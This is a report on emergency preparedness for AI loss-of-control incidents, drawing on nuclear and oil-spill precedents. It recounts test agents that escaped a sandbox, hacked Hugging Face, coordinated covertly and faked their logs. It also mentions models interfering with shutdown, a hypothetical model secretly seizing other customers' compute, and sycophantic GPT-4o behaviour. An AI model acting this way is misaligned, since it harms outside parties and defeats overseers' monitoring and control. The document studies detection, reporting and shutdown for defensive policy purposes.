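During the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident, officials in Tokyo made the evacuation decisions. The evacuation radius grew from 2 km on the first evening to 20 km a day later. Japan's parliamentary investigation commission reported in July 2012 that only about a fifth of residents in the towns hosting the plant knew of the accident when the government ordered people within 3 km to leave. Many families moved several times, and some unknowingly went to places with more radiation than the ones they had left. About 150,000 people left their homes.

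The Fukushima evacuation itself killed people. Japan's parliamentary commission counted at least 60 deaths by the end of March 2011 among patients and residents moved from hospitals and nursing homes, some of whom had spent hours on buses without medical care. Fukushima Prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to indirect effects of the disaster, such as exhaustion, interrupted treatment and long displacement. That count includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami, so it overstates deaths from the nuclear evacuation. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation reported in 2021 that it had found no documented harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation.

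Many of the frail patients would probably have been safer sheltering until proper transport arrived. The case against moving them at once, without vehicles, staff or a hospital ready to receive them, is much stronger than the case against evacuating everyone else. The evacuation reduced people's exposure, and on March 12 nobody knew how much more radioactive material would escape or which way the wind would carry it, so these figures do not show that everyone should have stayed.

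At Fukushima Daiichi, workers took batteries from cars to power instruments and used fire engines to pump seawater into the reactors. In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered American plants to prepare for the same situation. Operators had to acquire portable pumps, generators and other equipment, store it where a flood or earthquake would be unlikely to destroy it, and plan how to connect it. The industry also set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, to deliver more equipment within 24 hours. The NRC added these requirements to its permanent regulations in 2019. Much of the equipment is deliberately general-purpose, since a portable pump is useful no matter what has disabled the installed ones.

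### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress required offshore operators in the United States to have plans for responding to spills. BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which the federal regulator approved in 2009, covered blowouts much larger than the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. BP wrote that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. It also listed walruses among the wildlife to protect, although none live in the Gulf, and named an expert who had died years earlier.

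On April 20, 2010, gas and oil from BP's Macondo well exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers. The rig sank two days later, and oil poured from the well about 5,000 feet below the surface. In January 2011, the presidential commission that investigated the accident reported that BP had no tested way to stop a blowout at that depth quickly. The proven method, drilling a second well to intercept the first, would take months.

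Engineers therefore had to develop a method during the spill. They first tried to close the damaged valves on the seabed with remotely operated vehicles. In early May they lowered a large steel dome over the main leak, but gas and cold water formed an icy slush that clogged it. Later that month they pumped heavy drilling mud into the well, which also failed. They finally fitted a tight cap with valves, called a capping stack, and closed it on July 15, after the well had been flowing for 87 days. They used the relief well to seal it permanently in September.

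The federal government estimated that about 4.9 million barrels escaped from the well, though a court later settled on a lower figure. The government also estimated that skimming vessels recovered about 3 percent of the oil, or about 150,000 barrels. In almost three months, they collected less than a third of the plan's estimate for a single day. The vessels and contractors existed, but the plan's estimate was the sum of the equipment's rated capacities, with too little allowance for oil spread thinly over a large area of sea.

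In November 2010 the government told operators that before drilling in deep water they would have to show they had access to equipment for containing a blowout on the seabed. Oil companies set up shared organisations to keep capping stacks ready. In July 2012 regulators had one of these organisations carry a stack to sea and install it on a test wellhead under nearly 7,000 feet of water. The industry had evidently been able to build such a device all along, but regulators had approved the plans without requiring one.

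### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke had described plans like BP's a decade earlier in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He examined preparations for several kinds of catastrophe, including the oil industry's plans for Prince William Sound before the Exxon Valdez spill and the plans for evacuating Long Island. He called some of these plans "fantasy documents", meaning that they had no real chance of working but still served as symbols of control for the organisations that wrote them and the public that heard of them.

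Clarke's argument depends on how much experience planners have. A city that floods every few years learns which parts of its flood plan work. Nobody had cleaned up a very large spill in Prince William Sound, so the planners had no results to learn from. In such cases, Clarke argues, organisations make an unfamiliar danger seem manageable by treating it as a larger version of a familiar one. A company that has cleaned up a hundred small spills can present a huge one as needing only more boats. Many of the planners believe what they write.

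A common reply is that Clarke asks too much of a plan. Real emergencies seldom follow the scenario, but people who have planned together still cope better with the unexpected because they know whom to call and have some equipment and practice. Fukushima is good evidence for this. After an earthquake in 2007 damaged another of its nuclear plants, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi gave the site an earthquake-resistant emergency building and stationed fire engines there to fight fires. In March 2011 the building became the headquarters for the whole on-site response, and the engines supplied water to the reactors.

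The reply makes a convincing case for preparation but a weaker one for written plans. The building and the fire engines helped because they were physically there, whatever the plan said about them. Hurricanes will hit a city whether or not it has a good plan, so even a poor plan probably leaves it better off. An oil company or a reactor operator, however, writes its plan to get permission to create the hazard. If the plan is a fantasy and the regulator believes it, the public may face a danger that an honest assessment would have ruled out. The same could happen if an AI developer used an emergency plan to justify training or releasing a more dangerous model.

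### Four tests of a working plan

The four cases suggest what a regulator should check before relying on a plan.

Emergency equipment has to exist and survive the event that makes it necessary. An inspector could quickly have found that the Fukushima offsite centre had no filters, or that BP owned no capping stack for deep water. A contract or a list of experts is weaker evidence of preparedness, because suppliers may be unavailable and experts may have died. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a way to cut off a model even when the company's own network is down or under the model's control.

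Someone must also have tried the response at close to full scale. The steel dome at Macondo used a method that had worked in shallow water, but in deep water, gas and cold water blocked it. The 2012 installation at nearly 7,000 feet was much better evidence that a response would work at that depth. Some responses, such as evacuating a county, are too disruptive to try in full. Planners can then test the parts separately and say which figures, like evacuation times, are still estimates.

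A plan also needs the agreement of the outside parties it relies on. Suffolk County refused openly, so everyone knew its position. The hospitals near Three Mile Island had not refused, but officials considering an evacuation expected them to move patients faster than they could. Agreement is most useful when it includes staff, money and participation in exercises, and when the operator gets it before spending billions of dollars. An AI developer might depend on cloud providers, network operators and foreign governments, few of which it could command.

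Finally, the response has to do less harm than the hazard. Whether it does depends on who is affected and how much time they have, so a single order for a whole zone may be wrong for some of the people in it. At Fukushima, bedridden patients received the same evacuation order as healthy families with cars. Officials who switched off a power grid or communications network to stop an AI system would face the same difficulty, and they would need to know beforehand which hospitals could run without it and for how long.

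## Detecting, declaring and reporting an AI emergency

An emergency plan takes effect only once someone decides there is an emergency. Nuclear plants have instruments and written thresholds for making that decision. An AI developer similarly needs signals to monitor, someone to interpret them, a set of emergency levels to declare and a list of people to notify.

Before release, developers test whether a model can deceive people or break into computers. While the model runs, security software looks for unusual network traffic and logins, and another program may check the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. People outside the company may notice a problem first because their own systems are under attack. An engineer who receives one of these signals has to work out whether the model is misbehaving, the test is faulty or an ordinary intruder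 has got in.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found gaps throughout this process. Governments and developers had no common framework for loss of control, and experts disagreed on which capabilities could lead to it and which warning signs were best. Companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and no clear threshold existed for triggering an emergency response. Detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, although a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

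Somani and colleagues recommended a shared definition of an AI emergency, with criteria for detecting one, and escalation procedures that developers rehearse regularly. They also wanted governments to consider mandatory reporting. A year later, OpenAI had an incident in which staff had to judge an alert without an agreed threshold.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The test, ExploitGym, ran in a closed environment without direct internet access, and OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Agents running on two of the models escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26, gives a detailed timeline in UTC.

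OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around May 26 one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents' activity brought down an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and let the tests resume on July 7, but agents were on the internet again just after midnight on July 8.

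The first confirmed leak of internal data from Hugging Face came at 04:38 on July 11. By 16:07 agents were running their own commands on its servers, and they went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and the afternoon of July 13.

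Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its monitoring system uses language models to sort security alerts, and several signals together exposed the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, dates the discovery only to "earlier this week", which means July 13 at the earliest. The company advised its users to replace their access tokens and reported the incident to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose model was responsible.

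The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, at 12:03, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the tests. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned they had already been revoked. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

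| From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed leak from Hugging Face, July 11 | Discovery by Hugging Face, July 13 at the earliest | About 2 days or more |
| Discovery by Hugging Face | Its public notice, July 16 | Up to 3 days |
| First confirmed leak | OpenAI's discovery of its role, July 20 | About 9 days |
| OpenAI's alert, July 19 | First steps to stop the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
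| OpenAI's alert, July 19 | OpenAI's discovery of its role | Up to 36 hours |
| OpenAI's discovery of its role | Public attribution, July 21 | About 1 day |

Hugging Face had told law enforcement by July 16. OpenAI's technical report mentions no notice to any government.

OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. According to the technical report, however, OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert on July 19 concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which had not contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face.

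A reactor operator has 30 minutes in total to declare an emergency and notify the authorities. OpenAI took about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert to begin stopping the tests, and 23 days after the June 27 alert to tell Hugging Face. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the on-call staff, because they had no agreed threshold to apply and a test that asks models to attack computers produces alarming traffic even when it is working properly. If OpenAI had had a written rule that any unauthorised internet access by a model under test was an emergency, its staff could have declared one in May. A time limit on notifying outsiders would not have helped until someone recognised that there was something to report.

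OpenAI let two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The investigators also reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which would seriously undermine any monitor that relied on them. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed altered the logs that ultimately reach its monitors.

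The METR and Redwood investigation provides little independent evidence about OpenAI's delays. The investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. Their review covered the 18 days up to July 13, according to Mission Local, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, starting on July 7. Neither period includes the warnings in May or the response on July 19.

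OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of June 27, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for, and the next incident may look different. The plan sets no time limit for warning anyone outside the company.

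### Two proposed scales

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, have each proposed a scale for loss of control. Apollo's has three degrees. To develop it, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of which were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They compared those 12 by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

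They used the same cost estimate to represent both. A scenario that costs *C* dollars gets a score of

100 × log₁₀(*C*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

so that a loss of $550 trillion, the top of the scale, scores 100. The boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. It comes from a 2011 US government assessment that treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, adjusted for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Even without an adjustment for inflation, that figure would put the boundary at a score of about 54, so the choice of threshold matters.

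Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded loss of control, the middle degree, in which people can eventually contain the harm, though perhaps at great cost. The other four were strict loss of control, which is permanent and affects all of humanity, with extinction as the main example.

Moving an incident from deviation to bounded loss of control would require evidence that losses exceed the threshold and that the system is seriously difficult to contain. Responders may notice the difficulty as they work, but reliable loss estimates usually take weeks or months. Because the scale uses one dollar figure for both severity and persistence, it cannot distinguish an expensive failure that is already over from an inexpensive one that nobody can stop, which responders would need to know about sooner. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably count as a deviation because its financial damage was limited,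 even though OpenAI took nine days to discover its part in it.

Nobody could declare strict loss of control in time to help, because they would first need evidence that no later action could repair the harm. Stix and colleagues do not present the boundaries between degrees on their scale as exact, and they warn that control may be lost gradually, with no identifiable moment when it happens. The scale is more useful as a vocabulary for policy than as a test for declaring an emergency. Apollo Research argues that each degree calls for different legal obligations and responses, and that confusing them could lead governments to overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for serious ones.

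The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* takes its method from intelligence agencies. Analysts list in advance the behaviours that would signal a threat, called indicators, and then look for documented cases, called indications. The institute proposes seven indicators: an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals, manipulating people, deceiving them, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation, or drifting in its behaviour over time. It also defines warning levels from 0 to 5. The right-hand column below covers who could observe the evidence for each level.

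| Level | Evidence required | Who could observe it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or use | Nobody could be certain of it, and the institute has already found cases of all seven |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests | Researchers and developers, often before release |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator | Developers and users, if they recognise and report the incidents |
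| 3 | Several incidents in use, with a consistent pattern across deployments | Someone who receives reports from many companies, probably after a delay |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | Victims may notice harm quickly, but proving concealment may take an investigation |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale | Responders, after their corrections have failed |

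The Hugging Face intrusion is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But the agents acquired credentials without permission, coordinated in ways that circumvented human control, tried to deceive the program grading them and harmed another company, all of which suggests Level 4. Once Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, an analyst could also have argued for Level 3.

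Part of the difficulty is that the lower levels describe how much evidence has accumulated across the whole field. This helps a government decide how seriously to take the risk, but it is less useful to an engineer handling an alert on a Sunday, such as July 19. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, and its method suits that case better.

Both scales also depend heavily on harm that has already happened. Reactor operators do not have to wait for a release before declaring an emergency. The equivalent for AI would be thresholds based on the condition of the barriers, such as whether a model has left its test environment, holds administrator credentials it should not have, or is running in copies the developer cannot account for. OpenAI's staff had evidence of unauthorised internet access in May and of administrator-level control on July 5, so developers can observe at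 least some of these conditions in time.

OpenAI is developing thresholds of this kind to cover attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to circumvent other companies' security. But OpenAI is writing them for itself, whereas a reactor operator needs outside approval for its thresholds.

### Deadlines for telling the authorities

California, New York and the European Union have set deadlines for developers to report serious incidents. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI models, generally allows 15 days but only 24 hours if the threat is imminent. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. Deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI depend on the harm. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI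 Act.

The table's last column shows when each report would have been due if the rule had applied to the Hugging Face incident and the reporting period had started on July 20, when OpenAI discovered its role.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline for first report | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of the risk | 24 hours | July 21 |
| SB 53, other critical safety incidents | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | August 4 |
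| RAISE Act | Determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours | July 23 |
| EU Code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 days | July 22 |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness of the model's involvement | 5 days | July 25 |
| EU Code, death | Awareness of the model's involvement | 10 days | July 30 |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Awareness of the model's involvement | 15 days | August 4 |

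Even the earliest of these dates is a week after the last recorded action against Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public on that earliest date anyway.

The American laws may not have required a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies when a model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Each of these conditions is open to dispute, and Arnold and Llerena consider the last the hardest to meet. A developer might have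 to complete a full investigation before it knows whether it must report the incident, which defeats much of the purpose of reporting.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, took the same view of the result. One of its deputy directors told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

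A report that arrives after several days can still help other developers check their own systems for the same problem and help governments learn what models can do. California's law allows officials to pass incident reports to the federal government and lets developers file amended versions, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Amendments matter because early accounts are often incomplete. For example, on July 21 OpenAI described one of the models as "pre-release", and a week later it said the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release.

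But a deadline in days does almost nothing to protect people during an incident that unfolds in hours. At Hugging Face, even a 24-hour limit would have been too long, since the agents gained control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a detailed report would interfere with the response, the developer could send a simple notice first and a fuller report after dealing with the incident. They think many incidents, including ones like this, could have relaxed deadlines, while a small number would need a rapid response from law enforcement and others.

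Their distinction is sensible but difficult to apply at the start, when nobody knows how far the agents have got. A developer that finds its model operating on outside networks should therefore send a short warning within an hour or so, even if it cannot yet identify the victim. The warning only needs to include what the company has seen and how other organisations can check for it. However, no deadline would have helped Hugging Face between July 11 and July 19, because OpenAI did not know about the attack, so better detection would have saved more time than faster reporting.

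### The case against low thresholds

If developers and officials respond to weaker signals, they will catch more real emergencies but also raise more false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent runs a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. If only one run is dangerous and the monitor catches it, staff will receive about 1,000 false alerts along with the genuine one. At half an hour each, checking them would take about 500 hours a day. Staff in that position soon learn to dismiss alerts, including genuine ones.

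Stix and colleagues warn that calling minor failures "loss of control" would amount to "crying wolf" and make people sceptical of the serious danger. California's emergency office made a related point after the Hugging Face hack, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

An automatic safety measure can also obstruct the people responding to a real attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading AI models hosted by other companies. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It now advises other organisations to have such a model ready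 before an incident. A government order in response to the attack, requiring every provider to restrict cybersecurity work, might have made this problem much worse.

These objections are strongest against automatic shutdowns of services that people depend on. A developer that stops an internal test mostly loses research time, so there was little to lose by halting ExploitGym on June 27. A hospital that uses a model to manage its supplies could suffer far more from a false alarm. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. That is a good reason to prepare, but it does not justify shutting down a hospital's model whenever an alert has a 5 percent chance of being real.

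Graded responses, like the nuclear emergency classes, would reduce these drawbacks. AI developers could notify a small group of responders on weak evidence, pause an internal test on somewhat stronger evidence, and interrupt a public service only on much stronger evidence. Arnold and Llerena similarly recommend requiring brief notices for a broad range of incidents and detailed disclosure for only a narrow range. They would also let companies anonymise and combine some reports, because a developer that expects punishment for every problem it finds has a reason to stop looking for problems.

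## Shutting a model down, rolling it back and recalling it

Once a developer has declared an emergency, it can act first on the model by shutting down every running copy it controls, rolling the service back to an earlier version, or trying to recall copies that other people hold. Which of these will work depends mostly on who has the weights.

A popular AI model is harder to stop than a program on one machine because it runs as many copies at once, in data centres that may belong to several companies, and some of those copies may be directing agents on other people's systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, sets out the assumptions behind simply switching a model off: people identify the danger in time, they can reach the machines involved, and the shutdown does not create a greater hazard. These conditions can hold for a model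 on known hardware, but mostly because someone has prepared for them.

### The shutdown sequence

The order to stop has to come from someone authorized to give it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident response framework for AI developers, recommends that the response plan name who decides, and who takes over if the senior people are unavailable. It cites Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to pause production. Whoever receives the order also has to verify who sent it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

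Responders then need a list of every running copy, including the public service, copies that business partners host, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, copies that staff use for testing, and spare copies ready to take over if a data centre fails. Such a list goes out of date quickly, and the developer may not know exactly what a partner is running. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to record who can use the model, who holds the weights and where each copy runs. They also want contracts to require partners who hold the weights to comply when the developer withdraws the model.

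The next step is to stop new requests, which a developer can do at the gateway that passes them to the model. But there may be several gateways. Customers may reach the same model through an app, a direct connection from their own software, or a cloud company's platform, while staff may use a route that bypasses all three. Exceptions for important customers are another weak point. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company decides to disconnect even its approved customers, because attackers could break into their accounts and continue from there.

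Refusing new requests does not end work already under way. An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that carries out what the model writes. As Perez explains, a model asked to send an email only writes a request, and a program with access to the account sends the email. Responders can therefore stop an agent by stopping the program, whatever the model produces. But many of these programs run on customers' computers, where the developer cannot reach them. Without the model, such a program gets no further instructions, but scripts it has already started may keep running. Its owner may also have set it to switch to another company's model when the first one stops responding. Inside the developer's own data centres, server-management software may automatically restart any copy of the model that stops, so responders have to disable automatic restarts too.

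An abrupt stop can do damage. An agent stopped halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could leave some in the old database, some in the new one and some in neither. Chemical plant operators similarly shut equipment down in a set order because a sudden stop can cause the release they are trying to prevent. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state", but Perez notes that such rules seldom specify what counts as safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists, as an open research question, how to isolate the compromised parts of a system while keeping critical functions running. For most agents, it would be reasonable to let ordinary software finish or undo the current step before stopping the agent. But an agent that is attacking someone's network should be stopped immediately, even if the abrupt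 stop does some damage.

In experiments, Perez reports, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so every step has to work without the model's cooperation.

While shutting down the agents, responders need to revoke the passwords and digital keys the agents were using. Otherwise a leftover script, or anyone who has copied a key, can keep using them. The developer can revoke the keys it issued, but it has to ask other companies to revoke theirs, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face. Some keys remain valid until they expire, and an agent may have created new accounts that nobody knows about. Revoking too much at once can also lock responders out of the systems they are trying to save.

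If the software controls fail, or responders no longer trust them, they can cut the network or the power. Disconnecting the network stops a model from acting on outside systems, but it can keep running inside the building. Cutting the power means disconnecting the backup supply as well as the main one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this also stops any important unrelated computing in the same data centre, and recommends keeping such work elsewhere. Unplugging only the affected servers does less damage, but responders need an accurate list of the model's copies. Either way, the weights remain on disk and the model may start again when the power returns. A power cut also erases the machines' working memory, which investigators may need to find out what happened.

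Finally, responders have to confirm that no copy of the model is still running. If they check only the machines on their original list, they will miss any copy running elsewhere. They need evidence from another source, such as a data centre's power consumption, cameras or a physical inspection. Cloud bills are useful too, because providers charge by the hour for each chip. None of this is conclusive. Low power consumption shows that the chips are idle, but if consumption is high, responders still can't tell from it which model is running. Logs alone are not enough either, because agents can fake parts of their own logs.

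Restarting a model needs as much care as stopping it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing first, ideally with outside experts, and an extremely high bar for restarting any model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. Service contracts often guarantee customers a minimum amount of time online, so they also advise developers to include exceptions that prevent this guarantee from pushing them to restart too soon. A good argument for caution is that agents soon reached the internet again after OpenAI restarted its tests in July 2026.

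### Internal copies and training runs

Withdrawing a model from public use can leave the most dangerous copies running inside the company. Staff may be using an unreleased model with fewer safeguards than a public release would have, and agents running on it may have access to the company's own code, passwords and servers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so shutting down OpenAI's public service would not have stopped them.

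Stopping internal copies is less disruptive because no hospital or bank depends on them, but they may have easier access to the controls that responders need. If an agent gains control of the system that starts and stops jobs, as OpenAI's agents did with another internal service, responders cannot rely on that system. They need another way to stop the copies, such as accounts used only for shutdowns or a person in the data centre who can disconnect the servers.

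Training can also involve active agents. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the tasks involve using tools, stopping the weight updates does not necessarily stop the agents. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", defined to cover training as well as models in use.

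Engineers normally save the weights at intervals during training so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. Training can resume from the last of these checkpoints, so a pause loses fairly little work. Each checkpoint is also a complete model that someone could run, so it belongs on the list of copies, and responders have to decide which checkpoints to lock away, keep as evidence or delete.

Training may become harder to stop if it no longer takes place in a few large data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) considers networks in which many independent participants contribute computing power. In a fully peer-to-peer network, there might be no obvious operator to contact and no central way to stop the training.

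### Graduated corrections

Shutting down a model for everyone is an excessive response to a single customer's misuse. O'Brien and colleagues therefore proposed a range of measures, called deployment corrections, so that a developer can match its response to the problem. They drew heavily on an earlier list of safety controls by Shevlane and colleagues.

A developer can restrict who uses the model by blocking particular accounts or allowing only approved users. It can limit the rate of use, for example by capping requests per hour. It can restrict what the model does by filtering out dangerous answers, ending customers' ability to fine-tune it, or cutting its access to the web and other tools. It can also ban high-stakes uses. The last resort is full withdrawal, which may include disconnecting the power, destroying the model, or refusing to release it again until independent reviewers approve.

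These measures can be combined. If someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer might keep the model available only to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem. Some measures have to be automatic, because some failures do their damage before people can meet to decide on a response. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour.

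Another of their hypothetical cases shows how a partial measure can fall short. A user asks a model with internet access to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the model secretly replaces other customers' requests with parts of its own task. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15 percent of requests get irrelevant answers, and an hour later about 30 percent do. When the share of answers marked unsatisfactory reaches 3 percent, an automatic limit disconnects everyone except a small group of essential customers, who continue to get irrelevant answers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the service. The executives are asleep, so the team leader follows the written plan and orders a full shutdown. The team discovers only afterwards that the model was responsible.

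The 3 percent limit is less strict than it looks because, in this scenario, people see only about a tenth of the irrelevant answers, and automated systems receive the rest. If the limit applies to all answers, it is reached only when about 30 percent of them are irrelevant, even if every person who sees one complains. A developer that sets such a limit needs to know what share of the failures its signal can detect.

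Graduated measures work best when a user is the problem, since the developer can block that user without affecting anyone else. They are less suitable when the model is at fault, because it may behave the same way for well-meaning users. If nobody knows the cause and the model can act on other systems, it is safer to shut it down completely and then restore access in stages.

In practice, these options are only partly available. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI models in use, looked for documented procedures to limit access, suspend a customer, retire a version and close the whole platform, and found them partly in place at four vendors. It considers these procedures usable now against customers who misuse a model, but inadequate against someone who can fine-tune a highly capable one. Perez compared leading developers' safety frameworks and found none that provides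 for halting a model already in operation.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Rollback keeps a service running while removing the version that caused the trouble. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

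OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew a sycophantic ChatGPT update. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It monitored the results over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the sycophancy quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The correction took about two days after OpenAI recognised the problem, and users had the faulty version for up to five days.

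OpenAI says it took 24 hours over the rollback to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults, so this does not show how fast it could act in an emergency. But 24 hours would be too slow against agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, which took over several groups of machines in about half that time. In such a case, a developer would have to shut the model down before restoring an older version.

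The rollback was possible because OpenAI had a recent version that worked. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and the previous version had been serving users until that week. OpenAI had the weights, knew that they ran on its current servers, and had seen how the model behaved with very many people. A developer can be less sure of a version that has been out of use for a year. The software around it may have changed, and customers may have built products that the older model cannot support, for example because they now send documents too long for it to handle. It may also have security weaknesses that a later version fixed.

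Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version does not share the fault. OpenAI believes the sycophancy came from several changes in the update that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Rolling back the update removed those changes. But a dangerous capability that the model acquired in its original training would probably be present in every version built on the same base. A trick for bypassing the safeguards may also work on several generations of models.

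Product names do not reliably show whether two versions use different models. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, were the same underlying model with different safeguards, so switching from one to the other would not have removed a fault in the model.

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to withdraw earlier versions too when it is unclear whether they share the fault. In their antiviral case, the company tests earlier models for the same behaviour before putting any back into service. It also urges other developers to deny internet access to any existing model trained with more than 70 percent as much computing as the faulty one.

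Such a policy requires a test for the fault, which a developer may not have. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. Without a test, responders know only that nobody has yet noticed the fault in the older version. A developer could prepare by keeping at least one older version ready to run, if possible one built on a different base model, and retesting it whenever someone discovers a new kind of failure.

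### Weights that others hold

Once the weights are public, the developer cannot shut down or roll back the copies that others hold. The developer can release a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot make users install it. Companies that have built the model into their products inherit its flaws and have to replace it themselves.

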